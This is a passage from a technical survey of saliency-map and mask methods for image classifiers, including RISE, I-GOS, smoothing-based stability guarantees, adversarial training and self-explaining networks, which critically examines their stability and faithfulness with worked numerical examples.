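where m₁ to m_N are the random masks, p is their average value and the baseline is black. If the masks contain only zeros and ones, S(u) estimates the average score of the blends that keep pixel u, as Covert and colleagues point out. The method uses no gradients, so nothing steers the masks towards the classifier's weak spots.

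Each mask starts as a 7 by 7 grid, and each cell has a 50% chance of being kept. Petsiuk and colleagues enlarge the grid smoothly to 256 by 256 pixels and crop a 224 by 224 window at a random position. They don't mask pixels independently because tiny scattered changes can have adversarial effects, and because there would be 2^50,176 possible masks to sample from. A 7 by 7 grid reduces that number to 2^49, which is still about 560 trillion.

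A picture with only three cells shows what averaging does to an outlier. Suppose the robin classifier gives these invented scores:

| Breast | Beak | Score without the sky | Score with the sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| kept | removed | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| removed | kept | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| removed | removed | 0 | 0.9 |

The sky makes no difference except in the last row, where it scores 0.9 alone. A preservation search finds this flaw because keeping one cell of sky scores as well as keeping both parts of the bird. RISE instead scores each cell by averaging the scores of the four blends that keep it. The breast gets (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6)/4 = 0.75, the sky 0.675 and the beak 0.6. The breast still ranks first, but the flaw has raised the sky from 0.45 to 0.675, ahead of the beak.

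The effect is usually much weaker on a larger grid. An outlier that appears only when ten particular cells are in one particular state affects about one random mask in 1,024, and it can raise a cell's value by at most about 0.002. Boundary outliers that depend on a precise mask therefore almost vanish from the average, but a flaw that many different masks trigger remains. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues mention that a classifier may label an oval region on a plain background as a balloon, and many masks could produce an oval shape.

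### Two kinds of error

The first error comes from using a limited number of masks. In the three-cell example, the true gap between breast and sky is 0.075, and the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1.01/√N, so halving it takes four times as many masks. With 100 masks the standard error is 0.10, and the sky would rank above the breast in about 23 per cent of runs. With 8,000 masks it falls to 0.011, and the wrong order would practically never occur.

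Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. Over three runs with ResNet50, the average insertion score was 0.7267 with a standard deviation of 0.0006. In the pointing game, the standard deviations were between 0.1 and 0.6 percentage points, which they take as evidence that the random choice of masks hardly matters. But these scores are averaged over whole datasets, which can hide variation in individual maps. Some of their maps have a noisy background, which they attribute partly to sampling too few masks. Background cells have nearly equal true values, so even a small error can change their order.

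The second error does not shrink with more masks, because it comes from how the random masks are drawn. If each cell in the example is kept with probability p, the breast's score approaches 0.6 + 0.3p as masks are added, and the sky's approaches 0.9(1 − p + p²). The breast leads at p = 0.5. At p = 0.2 the sky leads by 0.756 to 0.66, because the masks remove the whole bird more often and so the flaw appears more often. The sky leads whenever p is below one third.

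Whether this is bias is debatable, since there may be no correct p. Sarpong and Commey list the distribution of perturbations among five choices that define what an attribution means, and argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. Choosing the distribution includes choosing the cell size. A cell in the 7 by 7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a beak ten pixels long nearly always appears or disappears with some of the sky around it.

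### How many queries an explanation needs

In *The Query Channel*, Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) ask how many times any method must run a classifier to identify the important regions from random masks. They treat the explanation as a message and each run as one use of a noisy communication channel. They focus on LIME and KernelSHAP, which fit a linear model to the classifier's outputs for many masks.

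Suppose k of d regions matter and every choice of k regions is equally likely at the outset. Identifying the right one takes log₂ (d choose k) bits of information. If each run supplies at most B bits, the number of runs T must satisfy

T > log₂ (d choose k) / B.

Five important cells on a 7 by 7 grid can be chosen in 1,906,884 ways, so identifying them takes about 21 bits. Identifying 2,509 important pixels out of 50,176 takes about 14,400 bits. If each run with a mask gave one bit, 8,000 masks would be more than enough for the grid but too few for single pixels.

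In their linear model, the output is the sum of the effects of the visible regions plus random noise. One run supplies up to ½ log₂(1 + V/σ²) bits, where V is the variance due to the unknown effects and σ² is the variance of the noise. If V is three times σ², the limit is one bit. Karakaya and Ercetin prove that the chance of an exact answer falls towards zero if a method needs more bits per run than this limit. Below the limit, a method that tries every possible set of regions eventually finds the right one.

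Practical methods need more queries than the limit implies. In a simulation with two important features out of twelve, exhaustive search began to succeed close to the limit, while the regressions that imitate LIME and KernelSHAP needed more queries. In another test, which used 300 queries on a photograph of an astronaut, the estimated map matched the known answer well when the picture had far fewer than 150 regions, but the match collapsed as the number of regions approached 300.

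That collapse is weaker evidence than it seems. The "classifier" only summed the brightness of the face and added some noise, and the map came from a linear regression, which performs poorly on any problem with nearly as many unknowns as observations. A better method might have worked with more regions.

A real classifier usually has no random noise, but image regions can interact in their effect on its output. For example, a beak may matter only when an eye is visible. Karakaya and Ercetin treat such interactions as another kind of noise. When they added interactions to a simulation without random noise, the error rate levelled off above zero. The regressions in that test used fewer queries than features, so the result doesn't show what would happen with more queries.

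The limit does not apply directly to RISE, which estimates an average for every pixel without having to identify the exact set of important ones. It also does not apply to gradient searches, because a backward pass returns a separate value for every mask cell, while a run in Karakaya and Ercetin's model returns a single score. Their result still gives a further reason to use coarse regions when random masks are the only source of information.

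### Averaging inside the search

I-GOS keeps the search for a mask but averages the gradients that guide it. Qi, Khorram and Li (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, replace the gradient of the class score at the current mask m with

(1/S) · Σ_s ∂f_c(blend of x0 + n_s under (s/S)·m)/∂m, for s from 1 to S.

With the usual setting of S = 20, the search uses 20 blends between the baseline and the current blend, adding fresh random noise n_s to the photograph for each. It still uses ordinary gradients for the area and smoothness penalties.

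Suppose the ordinary gradient is 1 at a pixel of sky, because of a quirk at the current blend, and 0.3 on the robin's breast. If the sky gradient is 0 at the other 19 blends and the breast gradient is 0.3 at all 20, the averages are 0.05 and 0.3, so the search moves mainly towards the breast. If the score is a quadratic bowl with its lowest point at the baseline, averaging changes the gradient's size but not its direction.

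Qi and colleagues compared I-GOS with Fong and Vedaldi's search on VGG19, using the same objective on a 28 by 28 grid. I-GOS reached a lower total loss with each of three sets of penalty weights (0.224 against 0.335 with the weakest penalties). Fong and Vedaldi's search had therefore often stopped at a mask even though a better one existed. This could explain some of the variation between restarts, though a lower average loss does not show that repeated I-GOS searches agree.

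They also removed parts of the method one at a time. A lower deletion score and a higher insertion score are better.

| Version of I-GOS | Deletion, 224×224 mask | Insertion, 224×224 mask | Deletion, 28×28 mask | Insertion, 28×28 mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.034 | 0.525 | 0.090 | 0.570 |
| Without noise | 0.056 | 0.419 | 0.087 | 0.563 |
| Without smoothness penalty | 0.031 | 0.371 | 0.084 | 0.518 |

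Noise improves fine masks a great deal but coarse ones hardly at all. For example, adding noise closed the gaps along each leg in the mask for a photograph of a daddy longlegs, so that the mask covered the whole legs. Removing the smoothness penalty slightly improves deletion scores but badly hurts insertion scores, as expected if the search then finds more adversarial deletion masks. Averaging therefore does not replace the restriction on the mask's shape.

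I-GOS took about 6 seconds per photograph on ResNet50, compared with 17 for Fong and Vedaldi's search and 62 for RISE. It also had a better deletion score than RISE at full resolution (0.042 against 0.120), while the insertion scores were close (0.585 and 0.564). I-GOS optimises partly for deletion, which explains some of the larger gap on that score.

The averaged direction is no longer the gradient of the objective, and Qi and colleagues say they cannot prove that the search converges. They never saw it diverge, but it sometimes stopped at a local optimum. In one failure, the mask was plainly adversarial, and the class score did not recover until almost every pixel had been restored. They found that such searches usually work poorly when the classifier's confidence is below 0.01 or its label is wrong.

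Fine masks are sometimes worth the risk because they can reveal details that coarser heatmaps miss. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes a network trained on more than 10,000 chest X-rays to recognise COVID-19. The successor method, iGOS++, showed that the network sometimes relied on characters printed on the image, whereas Grad-CAM only vaguely highlighted the chest.

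### Newer versions for other models

In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) extend iGOS++ to models that answer questions about a picture in free text. Such an answer has no single class score, so they compare each word fragment's probability given the original picture with its probability given a blurred one, and keep the fragments that depend most on the picture. In the answer "Leonardo da Vinci", for example, the later fragments follow from the first almost regardless of the picture. The score f is the total log-probability of the fragments they keep.

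They then search for one mask that minimises

f(x_m) − f(x_{1−m}) + λ₁‖1 − m‖₁ + λ₂e^{−γt}‖1 − m‖₂ + a smoothness penalty,

where t counts the steps. The λ₂ term makes the problem easier at the start and then fades away, which should keep the search out of poor local optima. It also pulls every early mask towards the full photograph, so searches from different starting points might agree more for a reason unrelated to the model.

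On one set of questions, Xing and colleagues' masks for LLaVA-1.5 had a deletion score of 0.366 and an insertion score of 0.811, compared with 0.679 and 0.441 for Grad-CAM. Using two separate masks, as iGOS++ does, gave slightly better scores on most measures but took 19.1 seconds per picture instead of 7.4. Replacing the blurred baseline with a blank image had a larger effect, lowering the insertion score from 0.811 to 0.644. Xing and colleagues say the fading term improves stability, but none of these scores measures whether two searches return the same mask.

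Another recent method, SEAMS (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026, *What Pixels Are Enough?*), averages over changes to the blend. It randomly crops, shifts, rotates, flips, blurs and recolours the blend, and searches for a small mask that keeps the network's output close to its output for the original photograph. An adversarial effect that works for only one in twenty of these variants contributes only a twentieth of its usual benefit. SEAMS fills the removed part with a mixture of blur and a heavily distorted copy of the photograph, which should make it harder to exploit one fixed baseline.

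Trędowicz and colleagues describe the masks as stable across random initialisations, meaning restarts on the same photograph and classifier. Interpreting this claim would require the control described for restricted masks. They also find that different architectures often rely on different regions while preserving the output about equally well, so masks that are stable across restarts may still change with the network.

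### Networks trained to predict masks

One can also train a second network, a masker, to produce a mask in a single pass. Phang, Park and Geras (2020) tested this on ImageNet with ResNet-50 in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*. Their masker takes input from the classifier's inner layers and is trained on many photographs at once, so it cannot tailor an adversarial mask to each photograph as freely as a separate search can. Once trained, it always returns the same mask for the same photograph. This removes variation between restarts, but retraining the masker may still change the masks.

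A masker can still learn adversarial patterns that work on many photographs. Masks trained against one fixed classifier with only a deletion objective were extremely poor, so Phang and colleagues also tried a remedy from earlier work, in which the classifier keeps training on masked photographs. They saved copies of the classifier along the way and trained the masker against randomly chosen copies, since a pattern that fools one may not fool another.

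They compared the two approaches on 50,000 held-out photographs, using an objective that combined preservation and deletion. The localisation error, the share of photographs in which a box around the mask missed the labelled object, was 35.7 per cent with the fixed classifier, 33.4 with the pool and 50.9 when the whole photograph was marked. The fixed classifier did better on a second measure, in which the marked region is enlarged and given to the classifier. The score is lower, and so better, when the region is small and the classifier labels it confidently. The fixed classifier scored 0.07 and the pool 0.13. Masks made with the fixed classifier also had a lower average value, 35.5 per cent against 47.1.

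This reversal makes sense because a masker trained with a pool of classifiers produces a mask of whatever *some* classifier could use, not just what the original one uses. Suppose the original classifier recognises robins only by the breast. When the masker hides the breast, the classifiers in the pool can learn to use the beak, so the masker has to hide that too. Phang and colleagues say that such a mask may be inadequate for interpreting one particular classifier.

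The pool may help with finding objects or learning which parts of a picture carry information. But for the robin classifier that relies on the breast alone, a mask that also marks the beak is less faithful, even if it matches the labelled box well.

### Guarantees when the mask changes

An average cannot move further than the quantities it averages. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, use this fact to certify that a prediction survives small changes to the mask. They replace the classifier with a smoothed version, which hides random regions of every blend and averages the resulting scores. Let q be the probability that a region escapes this extra hiding. The smoothed score for a mask m is

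g(m) = average over s of f(x_{m·s}),

where s is 1 for the regions that stay visible and 0 for the others.

Compare two masks that differ in one region. Whenever s hides that region, the classifier receives exactly the same picture for both masks. The pictures differ only in the remaining share q of cases, and a score between 0 and 1 can then change by at most 1. Changing one region therefore changes g by at most q, and changing r regions changes it by at most qr. The leading class could lose that much while its nearest rival gains as much, so the label is safe as long as

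r < (g_A − g_B) / (2q),

where g_A and g_B are the two highest scores.

If the lead is 0.8 and q is one eighth, the guarantee covers three regions (0.8/0.25 = 3.2). The lead cannot exceed 1, so at this value of q the guarantee cannot cover more than four regions for any photograph. To certify ten, q would have to be below 0.05. With 64 regions, the classifier would then receive only about three at a time, even when the mask keeps the whole photograph. Heavy smoothing reduces accuracy because a larger guarantee requires hiding more of the photograph from the classifier.

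The proof holds even if the regions are not hidden independently. One can divide them into eight groups and show one group at a time. Then q is exactly one eighth, and eight runs give the average without sampling error.

This guarantee covers the smoothed classifier's prediction when the mask changes, and may not hold for the original classifier. It also doesn't cover which mask a search will return, and two masks from different restarts could easily differ in more than three regions.

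Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, ask for less so that they can certify the original classifier. They reveal up to r additional regions at random and estimate how often the label stays the same. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, an estimate from N random masks is within ε of the true share with probability at least 1 − δ if

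N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.1 and 90 per cent confidence, 150 masks are enough, regardless of the size of the photograph or the type of classifier. An error of 0.01 with 99 per cent confidence takes about 26,500.

This certificate also concerns the prediction when the mask changes. Even if the certified share is 99 per cent, one mask in a hundred may still change the label, and a gradient search could be very good at finding that one. Jin and colleagues also report that mild smoothing balances accuracy and stability better than the heavy smoothing needed for the stricter guarantee.

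### Guarantees when the photograph changes

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, bound how much an attribution can change when the input or the model changes. In RISE, for example, suppose the score never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. If the photograph changes from x to x′ while the masks and the baseline stay the same, each blend changes by m·(x′ − x), which is no longer than x′ − x. Every score in the average therefore changes by at most L‖x′ − x‖, and so does the exact RISE value of every pixel.

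This bound limits how much the map can change when the photograph changes, and it holds for the original classifier. But if a change of length 0.25 can lower the robin score from 0.9 to 0.4, L is at least 2, and the bound allows every value in the map to move by 0.5 for such a change. In the three-cell example, a move of 0.075 was enough to change the order. The bound is therefore useful mainly for classifiers with a small L, and reducing L depends on how the classifier is trained.

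The same argument fails for an optimised mask, which can jump from one region to another even when every score barely changes.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify single pixels of a map from any attribution method. They add random noise to many copies of the photograph, compute a map for each copy, and mark the pixels with the highest values, a fixed share of each map. Each pixel in the final map is marked or unmarked according to the majority of these maps. A pixel without a clear majority gets no certificate.

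Suppose a pixel is marked in a share p of the noisy copies, and the noise has standard deviation σ. Moving the photograph by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. In the worst case, all the copies that mark the pixel lie on one side of a flat surface, and the move carries the cloud straight towards the other side. Even then, the pixel keeps its majority as long as

r < σ · z(p),

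where z(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, this gives 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a colour photograph, a change of that length is about a fifth of one brightness level per value.

The certificate guarantees the map's stability when the photograph changes. It applies only to the smoothed map, which can differ from the map of the unaltered photograph. It is also not evidence that the map is faithful to the classifier, since a method that always marks a disc in the middle of the image would receive a perfect certificate.

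None of these four results proves that gradient descent returns the same mask twice. One could apply the last method to an optimised mask by giving each noisy copy its own random start, and the proof would still hold for the majority map. With 1,000 copies and 300 steps each, this would take 300,000 runs of the classifier for one photograph. If half the searches mark the robin's breast and the other half its beak, neither region has a majority, and the method certifies neither as important.

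## Making the classifier's boundary smoother

If irregular decision boundaries make explanations unstable, one remedy is to train a classifier with smoother boundaries and scores. There is good evidence that this stabilises plain gradient maps, but much less evidence that it stabilises optimised masks.

### Adversarial training and curvature penalties

Adversarial training teaches a network to label the worst nearby version of each training image correctly. It looks for weights θ that solve

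minimise over θ the average of max L(x + δ, y; θ), with every |δ(u)| ≤ ε,

where L is the training loss, y the correct label and ε the largest change allowed to any pixel value. At each training step, an attack follows the gradient to find a δ that raises the loss, and the weights then change to lower the loss on the altered image. Paiton and colleagues found that this moves the boundary away from the images and flattens it.

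A label can stay constant around an image while the gradient changes a great deal. How fast the gradient changes depends on the curvature of the score. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, show that for every x′ within distance δ of x,

‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ δ · max |ξ_i|,

where the ξ_i are the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives of f at x. If the largest is 4, a change of length 0.25 in the photograph moves the gradient by at most 1. The bound requires a twice-differentiable function and treats its curvature as constant near x, so it holds only approximately.

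Their remedy, Smooth Surface Regularisation, adds a penalty on the largest eigenvalue to the training loss. Many networks are piecewise linear, so the second derivatives of their raw class scores (logits) are zero almost everywhere. The penalty therefore uses an approximate second-derivative matrix of the loss. With two classes, its largest eigenvalue is

p(1 − p) · ‖∇z₁ − ∇z₂‖²,

where p is the probability of the first class and z₁ and z₂ are the logits. This measures how steeply the logits change relative to each other, which differs from how the boundary bends. Halving both logits leaves the boundary exactly where it was, but for an image with p = 0.9 it cuts the penalty almost in half.

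The tests used attacks that change the gradient map without changing the predicted label. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, training with the penalty made maps much harder to change than ordinary training did, on nearly all measures. The penalty worked about as well as adversarial training, and sometimes better. On 200 ImageNet photographs, attacks designed to disturb the plain gradient map also disturbed maps made by other methods, affecting Integrated Gradients more than maps that average gradients over noisy copies of the image.

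### When the gradient points at the boundary

For a linear classifier with two classes, the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary at every point. In a piecewise linear network, the gradient at a photograph may instead be perpendicular to the extension of a boundary piece that ends before it gets near the photograph. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) argue in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* that making the network smoother brings the gradient closer to perpendicular to the nearby boundary.

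Their first result assumes that the gradient map g is stable around the photograph x, meaning that ‖g(x″) − g(x)‖ ≤ λ‖x″ − x‖ for every x″ within distance δ. It also assumes that the nearest boundary point x′ lies within that distance. If n is the boundary's normal at x′, then

‖n − g(x)‖ ≤ λ‖x′ − x‖.

The proof defines n as the gradient of the class score at x′, so the result follows in one line from applying the assumption at that point. With more than two classes, this gradient need not be perpendicular to the boundary. The true normal is the difference between the gradients of the two tied classes. If those gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the normal points along (1, −1), at 45 degrees to the first gradient.

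The second result concerns a one-layer network that outputs w·x when this is positive and 0 otherwise. Averaging the output over random noise with standard deviation σ gives a smoothed network with gradient g. Let x′ be the adversarial example nearest to x, and suppose the length of g stays above some fixed value at every point no farther from x than x′ is. By the theorem, g(x) and g(x′) then differ by at most roughly a constant divided by σ.

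The printed proof contains a gap. It derives an upper limit proportional to the distance between x and x′, then replaces that distance with a radius within which the label is guaranteed. The distance is at least as large as the radius, so the new limit may be too small. A direct calculation avoids the problem. The smoothed gradient is w·Φ(w·x/(σ‖w‖)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and therefore

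‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ 0.4 · ‖w‖ · ‖x − x′‖ / σ.

More smoothing therefore helps unless it moves the boundary away in the same proportion. But every gradient in this network points along w, so only its length can change. Real heatmaps are unstable because the pixels that stand out change, and a one-layer model cannot reproduce that.

The experiments compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at the nearest boundary point found by several attacks. For CIFAR-10, the average distance between the two gradients was 59.96 on an ordinary ResNet-50 and 1.23 on an adversarially trained one. For ImageNet, it fell from 8.48 to between 0.41 and 2.25, depending on the type of adversarial training.

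These figures overstate the effect of adversarial training if it also makes the gradients shorter. Two gradients of length 10 at an angle of 60 degrees are 10 apart, and shrinking both to length 1 reduces the distance to 1 without changing the angle. Vectors of length 1 can never be more than 2 apart, and some of the reported distances are larger, so the comparison did not scale the gradients to length 1. The attacks also failed to find a boundary point for 28 per cent of the ImageNet photographs on the ordinary network.

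A comparison within the ordinary ResNet-50 is more informative. On two measures, the map tended to fall more inside the labelled box when the gradient was closer to the boundary gradient, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.46. On two other measures, the correlations were −0.19 and 0.07.

### Boundary attributions

The same idea suggests maps that use the boundary directly and need no retraining. The simplest, the Boundary-based Saliency Map, is the gradient at the nearest adversarial example x′ instead of at the photograph. Since one piece of boundary may be unrepresentative, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta also propose Boundary-based Integrated Gradients:

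(x − x′) · ∫₀¹ ∇f(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

This is Integrated Gradients with the adversarial example as its baseline. The line from x′ to x crosses several linear pieces of the network, each with its own gradient. The integral averages these gradients, weighting each by its piece's share of the line, and so combines the normals of several nearby boundary pieces or their extensions.

The table shows the share of each map's positive values that fell inside the labelled box, for 1,500 ImageNet photographs.

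| Map | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Boundary-based Saliency Map | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Gradient averaged over noisy copies | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Boundary-based Integrated Gradients | 0.54 | 0.74 |

The gradient at the boundary did no better than the plain gradient on either network, which weakens the claim that the nearest normal is what makes a map interpretable. The integrated version did clearly better on the adversarially trained network. Part of the gain may come from the factor x − x′, the adversarial change itself, which may be concentrated on the object.

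Boundary attributions also remove the need to choose a grey or black baseline. However, the baseline now depends on which adversarial example the attack finds, so a different attack could produce a different map.

### Smoothing inside the network

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, from March 2026, tests whether adversarial training makes gradient maps more stable and whether blurring the network's inner feature maps helps further. It compares three versions of each network: an ordinary one, an adversarially trained one, and an adversarially trained one with an extra smoothing block. The block takes the feature maps A from an early layer and returns

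A + C(G(A)),

where G blurs each map with a Gaussian filter and C is a learned step that mixes the blurred maps. Adding the original A back preserves detail that the blur would remove.

The three datasets were Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Each average covers 1,000 test images that all three versions classified correctly. One test added noise to the image and used SSIM to compare the maps. Adversarial training made the maps more similar, and the smoothing block increased the similarity further, most of all on ImageNette.

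The other test, Relative Output Stability, compares the change in the map with the change in the logits. Lower is better.

| Dataset and map | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | With smoothing block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, plain gradient | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10, plain gradient | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
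| ImageNette, plain gradient | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| ImageNette, Integrated Gradients | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

Adversarial training made this kind of stability worse in all six rows. The smoothing block recovered some of the loss, though hardly any for plain gradients on CIFAR-10, and never made the network as stable as the ordinary one. A second table in the same paper gives 4.16 instead of 4.36 for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, which would be better than the ordinary network's result, so the smaller differences deserve little weight.

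The two tests don't necessarily contradict each other. Adversarial training is meant to make the logits change less, and a smaller change in the logits raises the ratio. If the change in the map falls from 0.3 to 0.2 while the change in the logits falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the ratio doubles even though the map has become more stable. The SSIM result is more relevant to someone who wants the map to stay the same after a little noise is added.

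The paper also includes a study of 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each rated plain gradient maps from all three versions of the network for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating for whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for the ordinary network, 2.99 for the adversarially trained one and 3.33 for the smoothed one. For trust in the classification, the averages were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. In side-by-side comparisons, 58 per cent found the smoothed network's map the most comprehensible.

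These ratings show which maps people find convincing, but not whether the maps helped anyone predict what the network would do. A cleaner map can also lead people to trust the network more than they should.

### Different seeds and different adversaries

A smoother network may give stable maps for slightly altered photographs but different maps after retraining. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-18 on 2,400 photographs of skin lesions in three classes, including melanoma. Adversarial training gave sharper gradient maps that mostly stayed inside the lesion. But networks trained identically except for the random seed, which changed the order of the training images, gave noticeably different maps.

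The maps also changed with the strength of the adversary, which is the largest total change the training attack could make. For one lesion, the map marked mainly hairs at a strength of 1 and moved to the lesion as the strength increased. The clearest maps usually came from strengths between 3 and 5, and maps at 8 or above were very noisy. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that each image may have its own best strength. But training at each strength produces a different classifier, so a user who chose the strength by looking at the maps would be choosing the classifier by how its explanation looked.

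They judged all of this by eye, so it is unclear how large the differences are. Some of the maps may accurately reflect networks that rely on different features, as may the masks for the retrained Alzheimer's networks.

### What carries over to optimised masks

Nearly all of this evidence concerns gradient maps. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues leave out methods that perturb the input, and Wang, Fredrikson and Datta state that their analysis does not directly cover masks like Fong and Vedaldi's. Margeloiu and colleagues tested a perturbation method that replaces square patches with a baseline and records the drop in probability. Its maps were often incoherent even on adversarially trained networks, although one network gave good results on several images.

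Masks may also benefit, because a mask search follows the input gradient too and should meet fewer abrupt changes of direction on a smoother network. The most direct evidence is Bansal and colleagues' restart test, in which masks for adversarially trained networks were more similar across restarts.

But a mask search soon leaves the region that adversarial training covers. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was trained to resist changes of length up to 0.5, whereas removing 70 per cent of a CIFAR-10 image moves it by about 11.6, by the earlier estimate. The training may still improve the scores at that distance, but its objective does not include changes that large.

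Smoothing the boundary can remove folds that lead the optimiser to adversarial masks, but it cannot break a tie between two equally good masks, such as those for the robin's breast and beak in the deletion example.

### The retrained classifier and its accuracy

Retraining also changes the network being explained. If a hospital wants to know why its current network classified a lesion as melanoma, a stable map from a retrained network doesn't answer that question, because the two networks may give the same label for different reasons.

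The objection no longer applies if the retrained network replaces the old one, because the new network then makes the decisions that need explaining. But the hospital would also have to accept the new network's accuracy. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, smoothing reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 90.9 to 80.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3 to 66.6 per cent on ImageNette. The smoothed ImageNette network makes about nine times as many errors as the ordinary one. Smoothing raised its accuracy under attack from 1.6 to 13.5 per cent, but few users would accept so many more wrong labels in return for steadier maps.

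Some of the accuracy lost to adversarial training may be recoverable. Margeloiu and colleagues froze the early layers of an adversarially trained network and retrained the later ones on ordinary images. Accuracy rose by about 3 per cent and the saliency maps became less noisy, but accuracy stayed below that of a network trained only on ordinary images.

### Warning about complex boundaries

A user who cannot change the classifier could still find out where its explanations are likely to be unreliable. In *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022; final version 2024) propose GPEC, a method that gives each explanation an uncertainty value, which should be higher near complicated boundaries.

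GPEC first samples points on the decision boundary and estimates the length of the shortest route along the boundary between each pair. The similarity of two boundary points is e^(−λd), where d is that length. With λ = 1, points joined by a straight route of length 1 have a similarity of 0.37. If the boundary winds so much that the route is twice as long, the similarity falls to 0.14. The similarity k(x, x′) of two ordinary inputs is an average of the similarities between boundary points, with more weight on points close to each input.

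A Gaussian process then predicts the explanation for a new input x* from known explanations, relying most on similar inputs. Its uncertainty is

V(x*) = k(x*, x*) − kᵀ(K + N)⁻¹k,

where k lists the similarities between x* and the known inputs, K holds the similarities among the known inputs, and N contains the variance between repeated explanations of the same input. The uncertainty is high when the known explanations contain little information about the new one.

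Hill and colleagues prove that bending a boundary made of flat pieces lowers the similarity of any two inputs, and they conclude that uncertainty rises with complexity. But the theorem also applies to an input's similarity with itself, the first term of the formula, so the theorem alone does not prove this conclusion.

The experiments partly support the idea that a simpler boundary reduces uncertainty. Stronger regularisation, which should simplify the boundary, lowered the average uncertainty from 0.236 to 0.078 on MNIST and from 0.378 to 0.063 on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it barely changed, from 0.029 to 0.028. Sampling the boundary well is probably harder on CIFAR-10 because colour photographs have more dimensions and more varied content.

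Most of the tests used KernelSHAP. For optimised masks, one could repeat the search on each photograph and put the variance between restarts into N. Even then, GPEC gives the most weight to the boundary near the photograph, while an adversarial mask may depend on a fold in the boundary much closer to the baseline. GPEC also wouldn't change the mask, so a user who gets a warning would still need a better explanation.

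### Classifiers that select their own evidence

If retraining is acceptable, one can also train the classifier to output an explanation with each label. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) do this with sufficient subset training in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*. Besides the usual class scores, the network outputs a value between 0 and 1 for each input feature. The features with values of at least 0.5 form the selected subset S.

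During training, the network first processes the whole image and selects S. It then processes a second image that keeps S and changes the rest. The training loss is

L_pred + λ·L_faith + ξ·L_card.

The first term rewards the correct label, the second rewards the same label for the second image, and the third penalises large subsets. This exposes the classifier to incomplete images. Hase and colleagues did the same with incomplete text, but here the network selects what to keep.

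Whether the selected pixels are sufficient depends on how the rest of the image changes. The other pixels can be set to a fixed baseline or to random values. In the robust variant, an attack changes them by up to 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1, to try to alter the label. The table compares this variant with Fong and Vedaldi's masks on ordinary networks. "Sufficient" is the percentage of test images that kept their label under such an attack.

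| Dataset | Masks: area kept (%) | Masks: sufficient (%) | Self-explaining: area kept (%) | Self-explaining: sufficient (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40.4 | 97.6 | 1.4 | 99.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60.7 | 92.4 | 13.0 | 90.4 |
| ImageNet | 79.0 | 90.9 | 0.5 | 80.9 |

The self-explaining network produces its subset almost instantly, compared with 266.5 seconds per mask on ImageNet. Accuracy rose by 0.15 points on MNIST but fell by 1.96 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 points on ImageNet. These losses are much smaller than the loss from adversarial training in the ImageNette experiment.

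The tiny subsets may show how robust the classifier is but reveal little about which pixels its decision depends on. The attack leaves the unselected pixels close to their original values, so the classifier still receives a nearly unchanged image of the robin. A classifier that resisted every change of up to 0.12 could select no pixels at all and still pass the test perfectly. When the unselected pixels of an MNIST image were instead set to zero, the self-explaining network had to keep 23.7 per cent of the image.

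In another MNIST result, the subset settled at half of the image when the penalty on size was close to zero. Bassan and colleagues attribute this to the random starting weights, which produced an arbitrary selection that was probably sufficient anyway. A retrained copy of the network might therefore select a different subset that works equally well. The published comparisons would not reveal this instability, because they measure only size, speed and sufficiency.

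An attack also cannot prove that a subset is sufficient, since a stronger attack may still change the label. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) instead uses a verifier, a program that can prove that no permitted change to the unselected features alters the label. The method applies to networks that process each feature separately and add up the results, and it searches for a sufficient subset from which no feature can be dropped. But the same input can have several such subsets, and the verifier could certify any of them.
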